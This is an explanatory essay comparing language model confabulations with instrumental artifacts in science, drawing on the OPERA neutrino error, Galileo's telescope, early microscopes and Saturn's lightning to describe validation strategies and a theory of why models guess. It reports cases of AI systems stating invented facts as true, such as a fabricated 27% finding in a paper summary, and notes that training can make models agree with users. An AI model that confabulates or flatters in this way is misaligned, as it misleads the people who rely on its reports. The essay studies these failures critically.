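# Telling accurate language model claims from confabulations with the strategies of experimental science

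## What are instrumental artifacts and language model confabulations?

Scientific instruments sometimes add features to what they show, such as a spot that is in the lens and not in the sky. These features are called artifacts. Similarly, large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent text that presents false or unsupported claims as fact. Such a claim is called a confabulation or, more commonly, a hallucination. Philosophers of science have described in some detail how experimenters tell artifacts from real effects, but how much of that reasoning applies to the output of language models is an open question.

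A famous artifact dates from September 2011, when the OPERA experiment, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, appeared to show neutrinos (very light particles that rarely interact with matter) traveling faster than light from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. CERN's announcement, *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, put the excess speed at 20 parts per million, based on more than 15,000 neutrino events. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, a paper that the team later corrected, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) explain that a badly connected optical cable let too little light reach the detector's master clock. This delayed the timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, which made the flight times come out too short. After the corrections, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds ahead of light,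 with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic one of about 8, so there was no detectable difference between their speed and that of light.

In April 2026 Claude produced a confabulation when Sam Illingworth asked it to summarize a research paper. The summary reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, a qualitative study of workshops in Manchester and Bristol where people wrote poems about environmental change. The paper does not deal with memory, and the 27% figure does not appear in it. The summary also got the year wrong. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) admits to catching the mistake only because of having co-written the paper.

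Both numbers were specific and looked like measurements. But the OPERA physicists had a diagram of their timing system and could test each link in it, whereas a person reading a summary has only the text to examine.

### How a language model produces text

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. The same question can therefore get different answers. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but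 his birthday is in autumn.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the words that come next in an enormous collection of existing text. The model is judged only on how well it predicts this text, so truth matters only to the extent that the text is true. In the second stage, developers adjust the model toward responses that people rate as helpful, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People like agreement, and Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) warn in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that this stage also makes the model tend to agree with the user.

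Developers then compare models on tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers who select models by such scores end up favoring models that guess. When they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, one answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context.

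The procedure described so far does not look anything up, but many assistants now add retrieval. Software runs a search and places passages from the documents it finds in the model's input, and the model predicts a continuation of the question and passages together. Retrieval gives the model access to facts from after its training and gives the reader sources to check. The model still generates its answer by prediction, though, and the answer can misreport the passage it is based on. In the view of Sharpton and colleagues, such tools change which errors are likely, but answers still need to be verified.

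### What counts as an artifact or a confabulation

An artifact is a feature of a result that comes from the instrument or procedure rather than from the object under study. A confabulation is a false or baseless claim that a language model states fluently as fact. The definition includes baseless claims because a guess can be right by luck. A model that picks a birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, but it has no more basis for the right date than for the wrong ones. Such lucky guesses are rare enough to ignore when there are many possible answers, but they are common on yes-or-no questions.

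These definitions do not quite line up, because the first concerns where an error came from and the second does not. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf supplies the missing distinction. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, counts an output as a hallucination only if it meets three conditions:

- it misrepresents its subject, on the usual reading of outputs of that kind;
- nobody put the misrepresentation there on purpose, as a scientist does who simplifies a model to make it tractable;
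- the model's own generative activity produced the misrepresentation, and neither the training data nor the user's input supplied it.

If a training set contains a mislabeled item and the model repeats the label, the output is an error but not a hallucination. By contrast, AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, has hallucinated compact folds for stretches of protein that have no stable shape. It did not simply copy those folds from bad data. Rathkopf describes hallucinations as unintended artifacts of the generative process, which puts them in the same category as the OPERA reading.

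This distinction is worth drawing, though it is somewhat blurred because, as Rathkopf grants, training shapes everything a model does. A falsehood that the model inherited also exists outside the model, possibly in the documents a careful reader would use to check it. The 27% figure seems not to have existed anywhere outside the model. The broad definition of confabulation covers both kinds of error, and a user who sees only the text usually cannot tell them apart.

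Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly, and in conflicting ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices). In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from bad data.

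Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, draw the boundary almost the other way round. They call a confident error a confabulation only if no rewording, change of instruction or change of sampling settings produces the right answer or an admission of uncertainty. If some variation does produce the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers. *ReFACT* (2025), a set of test questions about scientific errors, uses a broad definition closer to the everyday one, covering fluent, plausible content with subtle factual mistakes.

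| Kind of error | Broad sense | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on some tries, wrong on others | Confabulation | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer each time, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| The same wrong answer every time, learned from bad data | Confabulation | Something else | Confabulation |

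The disagreement over the third row, a self-consistent error, matters in practice because a method that detects "confabulations" in one sense may miss most of them in another. "Hallucination" is also defined inconsistently, so hallucination rates from different papers often measure different things. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with that word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one said that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so.

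### Nine strategies for validating an observation

In 1981 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether we see through a microscope. He wanted to know how we come to believe a result from a complicated apparatus when the apparatus could have created it. Hacking gave two validation strategies, which are kinds of argument that an observation is real. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, added seven more for cases where Hacking's are unavailable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes all nine, and each has a rough counterpart for the output of a language model.

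Hacking's first strategy is intervention. A biologist looking at a cell through a microscope injects fluid into it or stains it, and expects the image to change shape or color. If it does, the biologist has better reason to trust both the microscope and the image. With a language model, the user changes the question or a premise in it and sees whether the answer changes as it should. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level can ask again for the top of a high mountain, and the answer should be lower. Researchers with access to the model's internals can also intervene on its computations.

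His second strategy is independent confirmation. Biologists see the same pattern of dots, the "dense bodies" in cells, through several kinds of microscope, including ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes. The microscopes work on different physical principles and have different faults, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same spurious dots. Similarly, to check a language model's claim, one can ask a different model the same question or look for the claim in a source that doesn't draw on any model's output.

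Franklin's seven strategies are these:

1. Reproducing known phenomena, or calibration. A physicist with a new type of spectrometer first checks that it shows the Balmer series, the well-known lines in the spectrum of hydrogen. The counterpart is a known-answer test: the tester asks questions whose answers are already to hand and estimates the model's reliability from the results.

2. Reproducing known artifacts. Chemists measuring the infrared spectra of organic molecules sometimes had to put the substance in an oil paste. They knew the spectrum of the oil, so they expected to find it on top of the other one, and finding it gave them confidence in the rest. For models, a tester can plant an error and see whether it comes to light. *ReFACT* does this with altered sentences, "your DNA" turned into "your RNA" for instance, in which models must find the fault. The negative control is a close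 relative. Here the tester knows that the thing sought is absent, so any positive result is an artifact. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, the researchers asked 57 models about 200 species names that they had made up, and allowed "NA" as an answer. The models classified the nonexistent species anyway in about a third of the runs. The rate was 0.5% for the best model and 92% for the worst.

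3. Eliminating other explanations, which Franklin calls the Sherlock Holmes strategy. Scientists who reported electric discharges in the rings of Saturn argued that defects in the telemetry, lightning, dust and interaction with the planet's environment could not have caused the signal. With a model's answer, one lists the other ways in which it could have come about (a leading question, a misread document, a popular misconception, a plain guess) and tries to rule each of them out.

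4. Arguing from the results themselves. Robert Millikan observed between one and two thousand changes in the electric charge on oil drops, and every one was a single fixed quantity or a small multiple of it. It is hard to think of a malfunction that would do that. (Galileo's observations of the moons of Jupiter support a similar argument.) The counterpart is an argument from the structure of the answer: its details fit together in a way that would be odd if the model had made them up.

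5. Fit with a well-supported theory of the phenomenon. The accepted theory of the electroweak force required a particle called the W boson and predicted a mass of 82 ± 2.4 GeV/c², in the units that particle physicists use. Two experiments found candidates at 81 ± 5 and about 80. A background effect would hardly have landed on the right mass by accident. For a model's claim, one asks whether it agrees with what specialists have already established about the subject.

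6. An apparatus built on well-supported theory. Physicists trust electron microscopes and radio telescopes partly because they understand why the devices work. The counterpart would be a sound theory of how a model arrives at true and false claims, good enough to read the difference from its hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output. Alternatively, one can pass a claim to a device whose workings people do understand, such as a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof mechanically.

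7. Statistical argument. In the 1960s physicists hunted for new particles as bumps in graphs of event counts. They first accepted bumps of three standard deviations above the background, which chance produces in a given bin 0.27% of the time. But they were plotting a great many graphs. A thousand bins with nothing in them yield two or three such bumps, so physicists raised the bar to four standard deviations, or 0.0064%. With a language model, the analogous move is resampling: putting the same question several times and counting how often each answer comes back.

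Several of these strategies require only a chat window. Reading hidden states requires access to the model's internals, and checking fit with theory requires a person who knows the subject or a reference work that covers it.

### No guarantees

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no single strategy or fixed combination of strategies on the list guarantees a correct result. Experimenters have applied them carefully and still been wrong. The list is also incomplete. Physicists use as many of the strategies as they conveniently can.

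The OPERA team, for example, had calibrated the faulty link twice. They measured the delay in the fiber in July 2006 with light signals sent both ways, and in June 2007 with a portable atomic clock, and the two results agreed. Both were right at the time, but comparison with a neighboring detector later showed that the timing had shifted around August 2008, before the relevant neutrino runs. In autumn 2011 the team repeated the neutrino measurement with much shorter pulses from CERN. In about 20 clean events, the neutrinos still seemed to travel faster than light, because the clock signal was still passing through the same bad connection. ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, had its own timing system. According to CERN, it measured seven neutrinos, all traveling at the speed of light.

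### The likelihood ratio

Seven events from ICARUS could count for so much against 15,000 from OPERA because the weight of evidence depends on more than its quantity. The likelihood ratio expresses this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 does neither. Multiplying the ratio by the claim's odds before seeing the evidence gives its odds afterward.

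Suppose that a model is right on 70% of questions of a certain kind, and that when the user asks a question again, the model repeats a true answer 90% of the time and a false one 30% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 70 are true and 63 of those are repeated, while 30 are false and 9 of those are repeated. So 63 of the 72 repeated answers are true, and a repeat raises the probability that an answer is true from 70% to 87.5%. In terms of odds, the likelihood ratio of a repeat is 0.9/0.3 = 3, which raises the odds from 7 to 3 to 7 to 1. If the model does not repeat the answer, the ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and the probability falls to 25%.

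If we ask a third time, we can multiply by 3 again, bringing the odds to 21 to 1 (over 95%), only if the second repeat is independent of the first, both given that the claim is true and given that it is false. It may well not be, because the 9 false answers that came back could be self-consistent errors, which the model will produce every time. If those 9 and the 63 true answers all come back again, the second repeat has a ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 87.5%.

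OPERA's short-pulse run also had a likelihood ratio of about 1 between two explanations, fast neutrinos and a late clock signal, because each would have produced the same early arrivals. The run helped to exclude a third explanation, that the original long pulses had made the neutrinos' departure time uncertain. The ICARUS result could distinguish between the two remaining explanations, since neutrinos that really outran light should have arrived early on ICARUS's clock as well.

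## How did early telescopes and microscopes come to be trusted?

The OPERA physicists could compare their result with one from a neighboring detector that had its own clock. When Galileo Galilei announced in March 1610 that four moons circle Jupiter, astronomers had no comparable check. The moons were visible only through a telescope, an instrument that had been public knowledge for less than two years. Even so, astronomers accepted the moons within about nine months. People came to trust microscopes in a similar way later in the century, although microscopists also agreed for a time on structures that did not exist.

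### From buildings and ships to the sky

The Dutch spectacle maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a telescope in October 1608. Galileo, who taught mathematics at Padua, heard rumors of the device and built his own in 1609. His first version magnified objects three times, and within seven months he had one that magnified them thirty times. In August 1609 he showed an early model to the Venetians and offered it to their Senate for military use. People could check what it showed on Earth by picking out a detail on a distant building and then walking over to look at it, or by waiting for a ship they had seen through the telescope to reach the harbor.

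Galileo Galilei, in *Sidereus Nuncius* (the "starry message"), also gave readers a way to measure magnification. The reader draws two squares on paper, one with sides twenty times as long as the other's, and fixes both to a wall. The reader then looks at the small square through the telescope with one eye and directly at the large square with the other. If the squares look the same size, the telescope magnifies twenty times, the minimum Galileo thought sufficient to see what he had seen. This is calibration, the first of Franklin's strategies. It shows how much the lenses enlarge a sheet of paper in daylight, but it can't rule out that they add dots beside a bright point in a dark sky.

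Galileo's book came out in Venice on 13 March 1610. The University of Oxford's *Sidereus Nuncius, 1610* credits the English mathematician Thomas Harriot with an earlier drawing of the Moon through a telescope, from August 1609. But Galileo reported much more: mountains on the Moon, great numbers of unknown stars, and four moons of Jupiter. On 7 January he noticed three small stars next to Jupiter, two to the east and one to the west, and took them for background stars. The next night all three were to the west. The 9th was cloudy, and on the 10th he could find only two, both to the east. By the 11th he had concluded that the stars were traveling around Jupiter, and on the 13th he saw a fourth. He kept recording their positions for months, and the book includes the records up to 2 March, eleven days before it was published.

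These records show more than sixty arrangements of the moons and fill about 40% of the book. Galileo was much less forthcoming about the telescope. As the historian Mario Biagioli points out in *Replication or Monopoly?*, the book gives neither the size nor the focal length of the lenses. It also leaves out the diaphragm, a cover with a hole in it that blocked the badly shaped edge of the front lens. Galileo sent telescopes to princes and cardinals but not to other astronomers.

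### The trial at Bologna

On 24 and 25 April 1610, Galileo demonstrated his telescope in Bologna to a group that included Giovanni Magini, the professor of mathematics there, and Martin Horky, who worked for Magini. Horky wrote at once to Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, that the instrument worked wonderfully on Earth but poorly in the sky, where it showed single stars as double. Biagioli thinks Horky was probably right about the doubling. Early telescopes had a narrow field of view and gave blurred images with colored fringes, and an observer who had just seen a single star appear double had good reason to doubt the four moons Galileo had reported around Jupiter.

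A few weeks later, Horky published an attack on Galileo that contained evidence in Galileo's favor. Horky had seen two tiny spots near Jupiter on the first night and four on the second. Galileo's log has exactly the same configurations for those nights, and Kepler, who had copies of Galileo's records, noticed the match. Since Horky was hostile and did not believe that the spots were moons, we can be fairly confident that the two men saw the same thing. This is only weak evidence that the spots were real, because both men used the same telescope.

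Galileo left on the 26th, probably because he had to teach in Padua. Two nights were too few to convince anyone who doubted the instrument, though a few more could have made the regular motion of the spots clearer.

### Who confirmed the moons, and with what

That spring, Kepler publicly endorsed the discovery, which gave Galileo some authority, but he had not seen the moons himself because the telescopes at the Prague court were too weak. The actual sightings came over the rest of the year, with a break of about two months from late May, when Jupiter was too close to the Sun to be seen.

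| Observer | Sightings in 1610 | Telescope |
|---|---|---|
| Antonio Santini, Venice | May, and again in September | His own |
| Kepler, Prague | 30 August to 9 September | One of Galileo's, sent to the Elector of Cologne |
| Harriot, England | October | Not from Galileo |
| Peiresc and Gaultier, France | November | Not from Galileo |
| Jesuit mathematicians, Rome | From 22 November, confirmed by letter on 17 December | One from Santini, one of their own |

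Santini, a merchant with no particular background in astronomy or optics, had a good enough telescope within two months of the book's publication. Kepler asked Galileo for one in August, and Galileo gave him an excuse instead.

The Jesuits of the Collegio Romano, the order's college in Rome, were slower to accept Jupiter's moons, but their verdict mattered throughout the Catholic world. *„Nyní jsem hvězdným poslem já“* ("I am now the starry messenger"; Ledvoňová, 2016) traces how they came around. Their first telescope, which Paolo Lembo built, did not show the moons. In September Galileo advised them to fix the instrument firmly in place, because the pulse and breathing of someone holding it would be enough to hide the moons. On 1 October a friend told Galileo that Christoph Clavius, the college's senior mathematician, had joked that one would first have to build a telescope that makes the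 moons and then shows them. Historians disagree about whether Clavius really said this, but the joke expresses the view that the moons were artifacts of the telescope.

In late November the Jesuits finally saw the dots, with better telescopes. After sightings on four nights, Clavius was still unsure whether they were planets. The Jesuits then kept a log, and on 17 December Clavius wrote to Galileo that the dots changed position relative to Jupiter and so could not be fixed stars. His word persuaded others. Mark Welser, a correspondent who had refused to believe in the moons, gave Clavius's change of mind as a main reason for his own. Welser's conversion shows how much the Jesuits' opinion counted, but it adds no further confirmation because it rested on the same observations.

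These observers were largely independent of Galileo. Santini and the Jesuits had neither instruments nor building instructions from him, and the Jesuits thought their best telescope, which magnified 34 times, was better than those of his they had tried. This rules out a bubble or scratch in Galileo's own glass, but not a fault of the design, because the telescopes of 1610 all had a convex lens at the front and a concave one at the eye. (Language models that learned from much the same text can also share faults.) The dense bodies in cells, by contrast, show up in microscopes that work on different physical principles. A different kind of telescope arrived only around 1669, when Isaac Newton saw Jupiter's moons with an instrument that had a mirror in place of the front lens.

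### Why a faulty lens would hardly make moons

There was no second kind of instrument to check the telescope against, so the evidence for the moons had to come mainly from how they behaved. A single night's view was weak evidence. Suppose an early telescope showed spurious dots beside a bright planet half the time. Even if real moons were certain to be visible, seeing dots once would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.5 = 2. Seeing the same dots in the same places the next night would add little, because a flaw in the glass would produce them again.

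Luca Valerio, a mathematician in Rome, argued in May 1611 that the telescope could not be producing the spots near Jupiter, because they changed position from one evening to another. The same glass, pointed in the same way at the same planet, would put them in the same place each time, since a cause that stays the same does not produce different effects. The air, the mounting and the observer's eye did vary, but those variations should have scattered the spots in all directions. Instead, the spots kept close to a straight line through Jupiter and never strayed beyond a certain distance from it.

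That same month, Galileo jokingly offered 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that shows moons around one planet but not others. The joke relies on a negative control. If the lenses produced the moons, moons should also have appeared around other bright planets, and none did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stronger version of the argument, as an example of using results to argue for their own validity. A primitive telescope might well create spots of light, but hardly ones that undergo eclipses and move like a small planetary system. It is even less likely that the spots would obey Kepler's third law. According to this law, the cube of a body's distance from the center of its orbit, divided by the square of the time it takes to go around, is the same for everything that orbits the same center:

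R³ / T² = constant

In modern figures, the innermost of Jupiter's four large moons orbits at 5.90 times the planet's radius and takes 1.77 days, while the outermost orbits at 26.33 times the radius and takes 16.69 days. The cube of the distance divided by the square of the period is about 65.6 for the inner moon and 65.5 for the outer one, and a flaw in a lens would not plausibly produce that agreement.

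Nobody could have made this argument in 1610, because Galileo first published the periods of all four moons in 1612 and Kepler published the law in 1619. The Jesuits were convinced by weaker evidence, a few weeks of observations in which dots moved back and forth along a line.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Against Method*, doubts that this was good enough. He objects to the assumption that an appearance must be astronomical if it is regular and everyone sees it. Rainbows and haloes meet both conditions, but there is no colored arch where a rainbow appears. He notes that Kepler's borrowed telescope showed stars as brightly colored squares. In Feyerabend's view, accepting the moons as real required a new theory of vision, which Clavius and the others did not have.

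Feyerabend is right that regularity and agreement are not enough, but his own examples suggest also checking whether what we see depends on the observer or the instrument. A rainbow moves when the observer moves. Similarly, an effect of the lens should follow the lens from one object to the next. The dots near Jupiter stayed with Jupiter, whoever looked and whichever of the good telescopes they used, and they moved on a regular schedule that didn't depend on the observers. Even without a full theory of vision, we would expect this of moons and find it hard to explain as an effect of the lens.

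### What the telescope left open

The Jesuits also accepted what they saw on the Moon, but not Galileo's explanation of it. In spring 1611 Cardinal Robert Bellarmine asked the college's mathematicians about the new discoveries. They confirmed the moons of Jupiter and agreed that the Moon looked very uneven. But Clavius thought it more likely that the surface was smooth and some parts of the Moon were denser than others.

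Galileo's argument for mountains on the Moon, like his argument for Jupiter's moons, relied on change. Bright points appeared inside the dark part of the Moon, grew, and joined the lit part within two or three hours. On Earth, sunlight reaches mountain peaks before it reaches the plain, so Galileo inferred that the bright points were peaks at sunrise. Defenders of a smooth Moon could reply that its density varied in depth as well as across the surface. They could also object that the comparison with mountains on Earth assumed that the Moon is the same sort of body as the Earth, which Galileo had to prove. So by 1611 the two sides could agree that the unevenness was not an artifact of the telescope and still disagree about its cause.

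### Was acceptance easy or hard?

Historians have disagreed about how hard it was for Galileo to get his telescopic evidence accepted. As Biagioli describes the debate, Stillman Drake thought that the evidence was unproblematic and the critics merely stubborn, while Feyerabend held that it could not persuade people without extra hypotheses and propaganda. Albert Van Helden emphasized practical obstacles. In his account, a successful observer needed a suitable telescope, a good setup, a great deal of work, sharp eyes, and some talent for observing.

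Biagioli thinks that confirmation was fairly easy, that Galileo knew it, and that he kept good telescopes from other astronomers because he feared competitors more than doubters. The speed of acceptance and Santini's quick success support this view. So does Horky's report, since he saw the spots even though he was an opponent with every reason not to. But scarcity could also explain Galileo's behavior. Ledvoňová notes that good telescopes were hard to make and that even very important people waited a long time for one. The Jesuits failed for months with their own instrument.

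These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate three tasks. Making a good telescope was hard, though a capable person could learn to do it in months. Seeing the dots through one was not very hard. Establishing that the dots moved like moons took patience more than talent, and critics who looked for only one or two nights had not done enough to test it. They could reasonably remain unconvinced, but they had too little evidence to say that the moons were artifacts.

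### Animalcules and globules

In October 1676 Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a cloth merchant in Delft, wrote to the Royal Society in London about tiny living creatures he had seen in water. English readers came to know them as animalcules. Leeuwenhoek used very small single lenses he made himself, and like Galileo he kept his best methods secret. He sent statements from eight witnesses, but they had looked through his instruments.

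The Royal Society's first attempts to see the creatures failed. In November 1677 Robert Hooke, the Society's curator of experiments, succeeded with his own microscope and his own pepper water, prepared as Leeuwenhoek described, and he showed the creatures to other members. Hooke's repetition had much the same value as Santini's. It ruled out a peculiarity of Leeuwenhoek's lenses or samples, but not a fault common to all such microscopes. Movement helped here too, because a defect in a lens would not swim about as the animalcules did.

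Agreement among observers could also mislead. In the early nineteenth century, several microscopists reported that animal tissue consists of tiny globules. In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards gave their diameter as about 1/300 of a millimeter in all the tissues he had examined. Four years later, Thomas Hodgkin and Joseph Jackson Lister looked at muscle and other tissues through a microscope with better lenses, which Lister had designed, and found no such globules. Later writers blamed many of the globules on aberration, which turns fine detail into small round blurs because the lens doesn't bring all the light from one point back together at one point.

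The globules were regular, and more than one observer saw them, so they support Feyerabend's warning better than Jupiter's moons do. In hindsight, their regularity suggested an artifact, because they looked the same in one tissue after another, as blurs from a lens would. Jupiter's moons appeared in one place, and their arrangement changed from night to night. But real structures can also be uniform, so it took a lens with less aberration to settle the matter.

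Biologists went on trusting most of what they had seen through microscopes even after lenses improved and the theory of the microscope changed. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes fine detail, is essential to how a microscope forms an image. The earlier theory had treated the image as a simple enlargement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hacking's explanation is that biologists' trust rested on interventions such as staining cells as well as on theory. A user can often trust an instrument without the right theory of it, but theory helps to show where its artifacts lie, and the globules were removed by understanding and correcting the faults of lenses.

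### Carrying trust into a new domain

The people who trusted the telescope in the sky had mostly tested it on Earth. Philip Kitcher (2001), in *Real Realism*, takes this as a model for how we can come to know about things that we cannot observe, and calls it the Galilean strategy. P. D. Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, sets out the argument in steps and adds a premise to it. With this addition, we may rely on a method for matters that we cannot check in any other way if:

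- it gives correct answers where we can check them, up to and along the blurry boundary where checking stops;
- the reasons people have for thinking that the boundary makes a difference are mistaken;
- there is a positive reason to think that success on one side of the boundary carries over to the other.

The telescope did well on all of these. Near the boundary of unaided vision, it let people with ordinary eyesight make out details that only the sharp-eyed could otherwise see, both on land and, for some things, in the sky. The main reason to think the sky was different was the Aristotelian view that the heavens consist of a special, unchanging substance. Galileo weakened this argument by cataloging changes in the heavens. Magnus adds a positive reason to trust the telescope when it was pointed at the sky, which is that it was the same tube with the same lenses, used in the same way. Galileo's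 contemporaries had no complete theory of the telescope, but they could reasonably assume that the lenses affected light from Jupiter much as they affected light from a ship.

The argument is particularly clear for microscopes. Hacking describes tiny metal grids that technicians make by photographically shrinking a larger grid. We can imagine a series of these grids, from one anybody can see to one too small for the sharpest eyes. If a microscope shows the visible grids correctly, we have little reason to think it starts to fail just below the size we can see. We can then use optical microscopes to check electron microscopes in the range where both work.

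The philosopher Bas van Fraassen is not persuaded that we have to take such steps. Someone who sees a tree reflected in water can also look at the tree and compare the two. Nobody can compare a microscope's image of a single-celled animal with an unaided view of it, so van Fraassen thinks we may either believe in the animal or suspend judgment. The grids do not give us that unaided view, but they make it harder to explain why a microscope would go wrong exactly at the limit of human eyesight, since that limit depends on our eyes and not on the instrument.

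Kitcher also wanted to use the strategy to argue that successful scientific theories are generally true. Magnus disagrees, because a telescope is one object with one set of lenses, whereas theories aren't physical objects and successful ones have no common makeup. We therefore don't have much reason to expect the others to be true just because some proved true when we could check.

A language model resembles a telescope in that the same program with the same internal numbers answers every question, but the two differ in an important way. A lens bends light from a ship and light from Jupiter by the same rule and holds no information about either, whereas what a model gets right depends heavily on what its training text contained. The questions that are easiest for us to check tend to be those whose answers people have already written down, often many times, so they are also the ones on which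 the model has had the most text to learn from. The boundary between what we can and cannot check therefore roughly follows how much relevant text the model was trained on, which affects its reliability. For a microscope, the limit of eyesight is an arbitrary line.

Correct answers to known questions can therefore support a new answer only if the new question is similar in the ways that affect how the model answers, and using the same model for both doesn't guarantee that. The similarity is easier to defend for some tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text. Suppose a researcher gives a model the full text of several papers they know well, checks its summaries, and then asks it to summarize an unfamiliar paper, again supplying the text. The information is in the input both times, so the model is doing much the same job, which is closer to pointing one telescope at a ship and then at Jupiter.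 But the familiar papers may be famous ones whose summaries appear in the training text, so a fairer test would use papers as obscure as the new one.

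## What makes a language model produce false claims?

A user who has no suitable test questions can still consider how a particular answer might have gone wrong and try to rule out each possibility. Franklin calls this process of elimination the Sherlock Holmes strategy. It requires a complete list of possible errors and good reasons for ruling out each one. Scientists who studied radio signals from Saturn had difficulty meeting both requirements.

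### Lightning on Saturn

Voyager 1 detected short, strong bursts of radio noise as it flew past Saturn in November 1980, and Voyager 2 detected more in August 1981. *Atmospheric Electricity at Saturn* (Fischer, Gurnett and colleagues, 2008) describes how the bursts extended to very low frequencies. Low-frequency waves have trouble getting out through a planet's ionosphere, the electrically charged upper part of its atmosphere, so lightning in the clouds below seemed an unlikely cause. The Voyager scientists concluded that the discharges might be in the rings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case as its example of elimination, with lightning among the excluded causes.

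But the cause was lightning. *Saturn's electrostatic discharges*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, pointed out that the bursts resembled lightning on other planets and did not require an exotic mechanism in the rings. In 1983 Michael Kaiser and colleagues worked out where the spacecraft could detect the bursts from, and concluded that the source was in the atmosphere. The Cassini spacecraft later found that the bursts came and went with bright storm clouds. In early 2006 the bursts recurred every 10.662 hours, and the cloud below circled the planet every 10.665 hours. Cassini photographed the flashes in August 2009, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *First Lightning Flashes on Saturn* (2010).

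The location of the Voyager storms was a separate puzzle. Their bursts had recurred roughly every 10 hours and 10 minutes, which matches the rotation of the atmosphere at the equator, so Fischer and colleagues still placed the storms there in 2008, although Voyager's cameras had shown no storm clouds there. *Scientists Solve a 45-Year-Old Mystery of Lightning on Saturn* (Czech Academy of Sciences, 2026) describes a new analysis that puts the storms at 35° north, where the cameras did show clouds. Saturn's ionosphere bends radio waves over the horizon, which made the period look shorter than it was. Researchers in the 1980s didn't know about this effect, so they couldn't have ruled it out.

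The two Voyagers carried identical radio instruments. Their agreement was good evidence that the bursts were real, but it couldn't show whether they came from the rings or the clouds. With a language model, too, it helps to ask how each source of error works, what trace it leaves in the text, and which check would reveal it.

### Facts that the training data barely determines

Some facts, such as how to form a plural, follow a pattern that a model can learn, but others, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be inferred from anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to ordinary text will tend to get the second kind wrong even if the text contains no errors. Their proof relates a model's ability to write true statements to its ability to recognize them.

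Take a set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors. A judge sees either a valid statement drawn from the training text or an error picked at random, with equal chances, and must decide which it is. Any language model can serve as the judge. We count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and as an "error" otherwise. If V is the number of valid statements, then:

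model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ

The judge accepts an error when the model writes that error with a probability above 1/E. Each such mistake adds only half of 1/E to the judge's error rate, which is where the factor of 2 comes from. The judge can also reject a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. Other valid statements below the threshold can take up at most V/E of the missing probability, so most of the rest goes to errors.

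This last step assumes that δ is small. It measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

Suppose someone's birthday is missing from the training data and the model can't answer "I don't know". One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. As a judge, it therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. Since δ is zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

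The theory estimates how many facts are in this position by counting those that appear exactly once in training, a method due to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many others they have not seen at all. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, roughly 20% of birthday questions will concern people missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. These errors need not be about the people whose birthdays appeared once, since those birthdays are used to estimate how many others never appeared.

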